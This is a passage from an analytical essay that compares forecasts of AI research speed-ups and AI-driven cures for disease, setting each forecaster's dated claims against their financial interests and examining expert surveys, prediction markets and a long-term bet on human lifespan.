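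Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the pace had doubled and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. From these figures they calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%, and they have not worked out why their model was so far off. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, in which case the same calculation gives a speed-up of less than 1.4-fold.

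AI Futures Project's forecasts change quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that there are many sceptics.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change in society. In medicine, they criticise both those who assume superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly everything and those who point to slow clinical trials and end the discussion there. They would rather ask how to make trials faster, for example by finding out what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the testing.

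This is a sensible research programme, but it gives no date, so events can hardly prove it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor developed the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a large medical advance in twenty years would fit their view.

The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

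| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Condition | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AI helps to cure all disease | About 2036 | None stated | Runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion in November 2026 |
| Amodei | AI helps to cure most diseases | 2031–2036 | Powerful AI arrives (in the original essay) | Runs Anthropic, which has its own drug projects and has just sold shares |
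| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Want companies to pause or slow AI development |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions set the pace of change | None | None | Are starting an organisation to study such bottlenecks |
| Dogum, editor of a drug discovery publication | AI will not cure most diseases | By 2036 | None; he doubts that even superintelligence could do it | Writes for the drug industry |

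Anthropic's chief executive had an unusually strong reason to sound hopeful that month, because the company's stock market listing was the largest on record, according to Dogum. A financial interest does not make a forecast wrong, and the people who know most about a technology often work on it.

### What panels and markets can add

LEAP collects forecasts from people with less at stake. In its science survey, experts forecast what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter of experts forecast 50% for 2040 and the bottom quarter 10%.

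Even if AI discovered 50% of new drugs, that would not imply a compressed century, because patients would hardly notice if the number and quality of new drugs stayed the same. The share also depends on what counts as "AI-discovered", which companies dispute. According to LEAP, the experts who answered the survey were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. They probably know more about AI than about clinical trials. For materials science, they forecast how many papers will involve AI in 2030, which is a poor guide to how many useful materials will result.

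Survey wording can also mislead readers. One survey asked experts what share of the panel would later choose rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario that includes AI developing new cancer cures on its own, as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which Wladawsky-Berger reports as the chance that the scenario will happen. But an expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of their colleagues to disagree. A critic spotted the problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report.

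The panel's views may also have changed since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from the first survey about AI's overall effect on society.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, work poorly over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if a drug has extended human life by ten years. With interest rates at 5%, it would be worth about 50 cents today even if everyone were certain it would pay out, unless the market paid interest on the money. Traders would also have to agree on how to measure the extra years.

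In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Jay Olshansky, who later published the case against radical life extension, that somebody already alive would reach 150. Each put $150 into a fund and later doubled the stake. The winner's heirs will collect in 2150, and if the fund grows at 9% a year, they will get more than $100 million. The bet shows that both men were serious about their predictions, but the result will come too late to be useful.

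### Disagreeing about when, and about what follows

A dated forecast of a cure combines two estimates:

date of the cure = date powerful AI arrives + time from powerful AI to the cure

Hassabis has become much more optimistic about AI but not about medicine, which shows why it helps to separate the two forecasts. In 2025 he expected human-level AI in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035, and the end of disease by about 2035. Taken literally, that left at most five years between the two. By October 2026 he expected human-level AI in two to three years, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), but he still put the end of disease roughly a decade away. The gap had therefore grown to seven or eight years.

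For medicine, disagreement about the second estimate, how long cures take once AI beats top experts, matters more. If that AI arrives at the start of 2028, Amodei's five to ten years would put the cures in 2033–2038. If it arrives in 2030, they would come in 2035–2040. But if the second step takes thirty years, the cures arrive around 2060 in both cases. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's growth paths, even rapid automation can leave growth slow for decades while a few tasks remain hard to automate.

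Kapoor and colleagues have reasons to doubt both the AI Futures Project's dates and the idea that cures would quickly follow. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Dogum objects only to the idea that cures would quickly follow. He thinks too much about biology remains unknown, and he would presumably say the same if superintelligence arrived next year.
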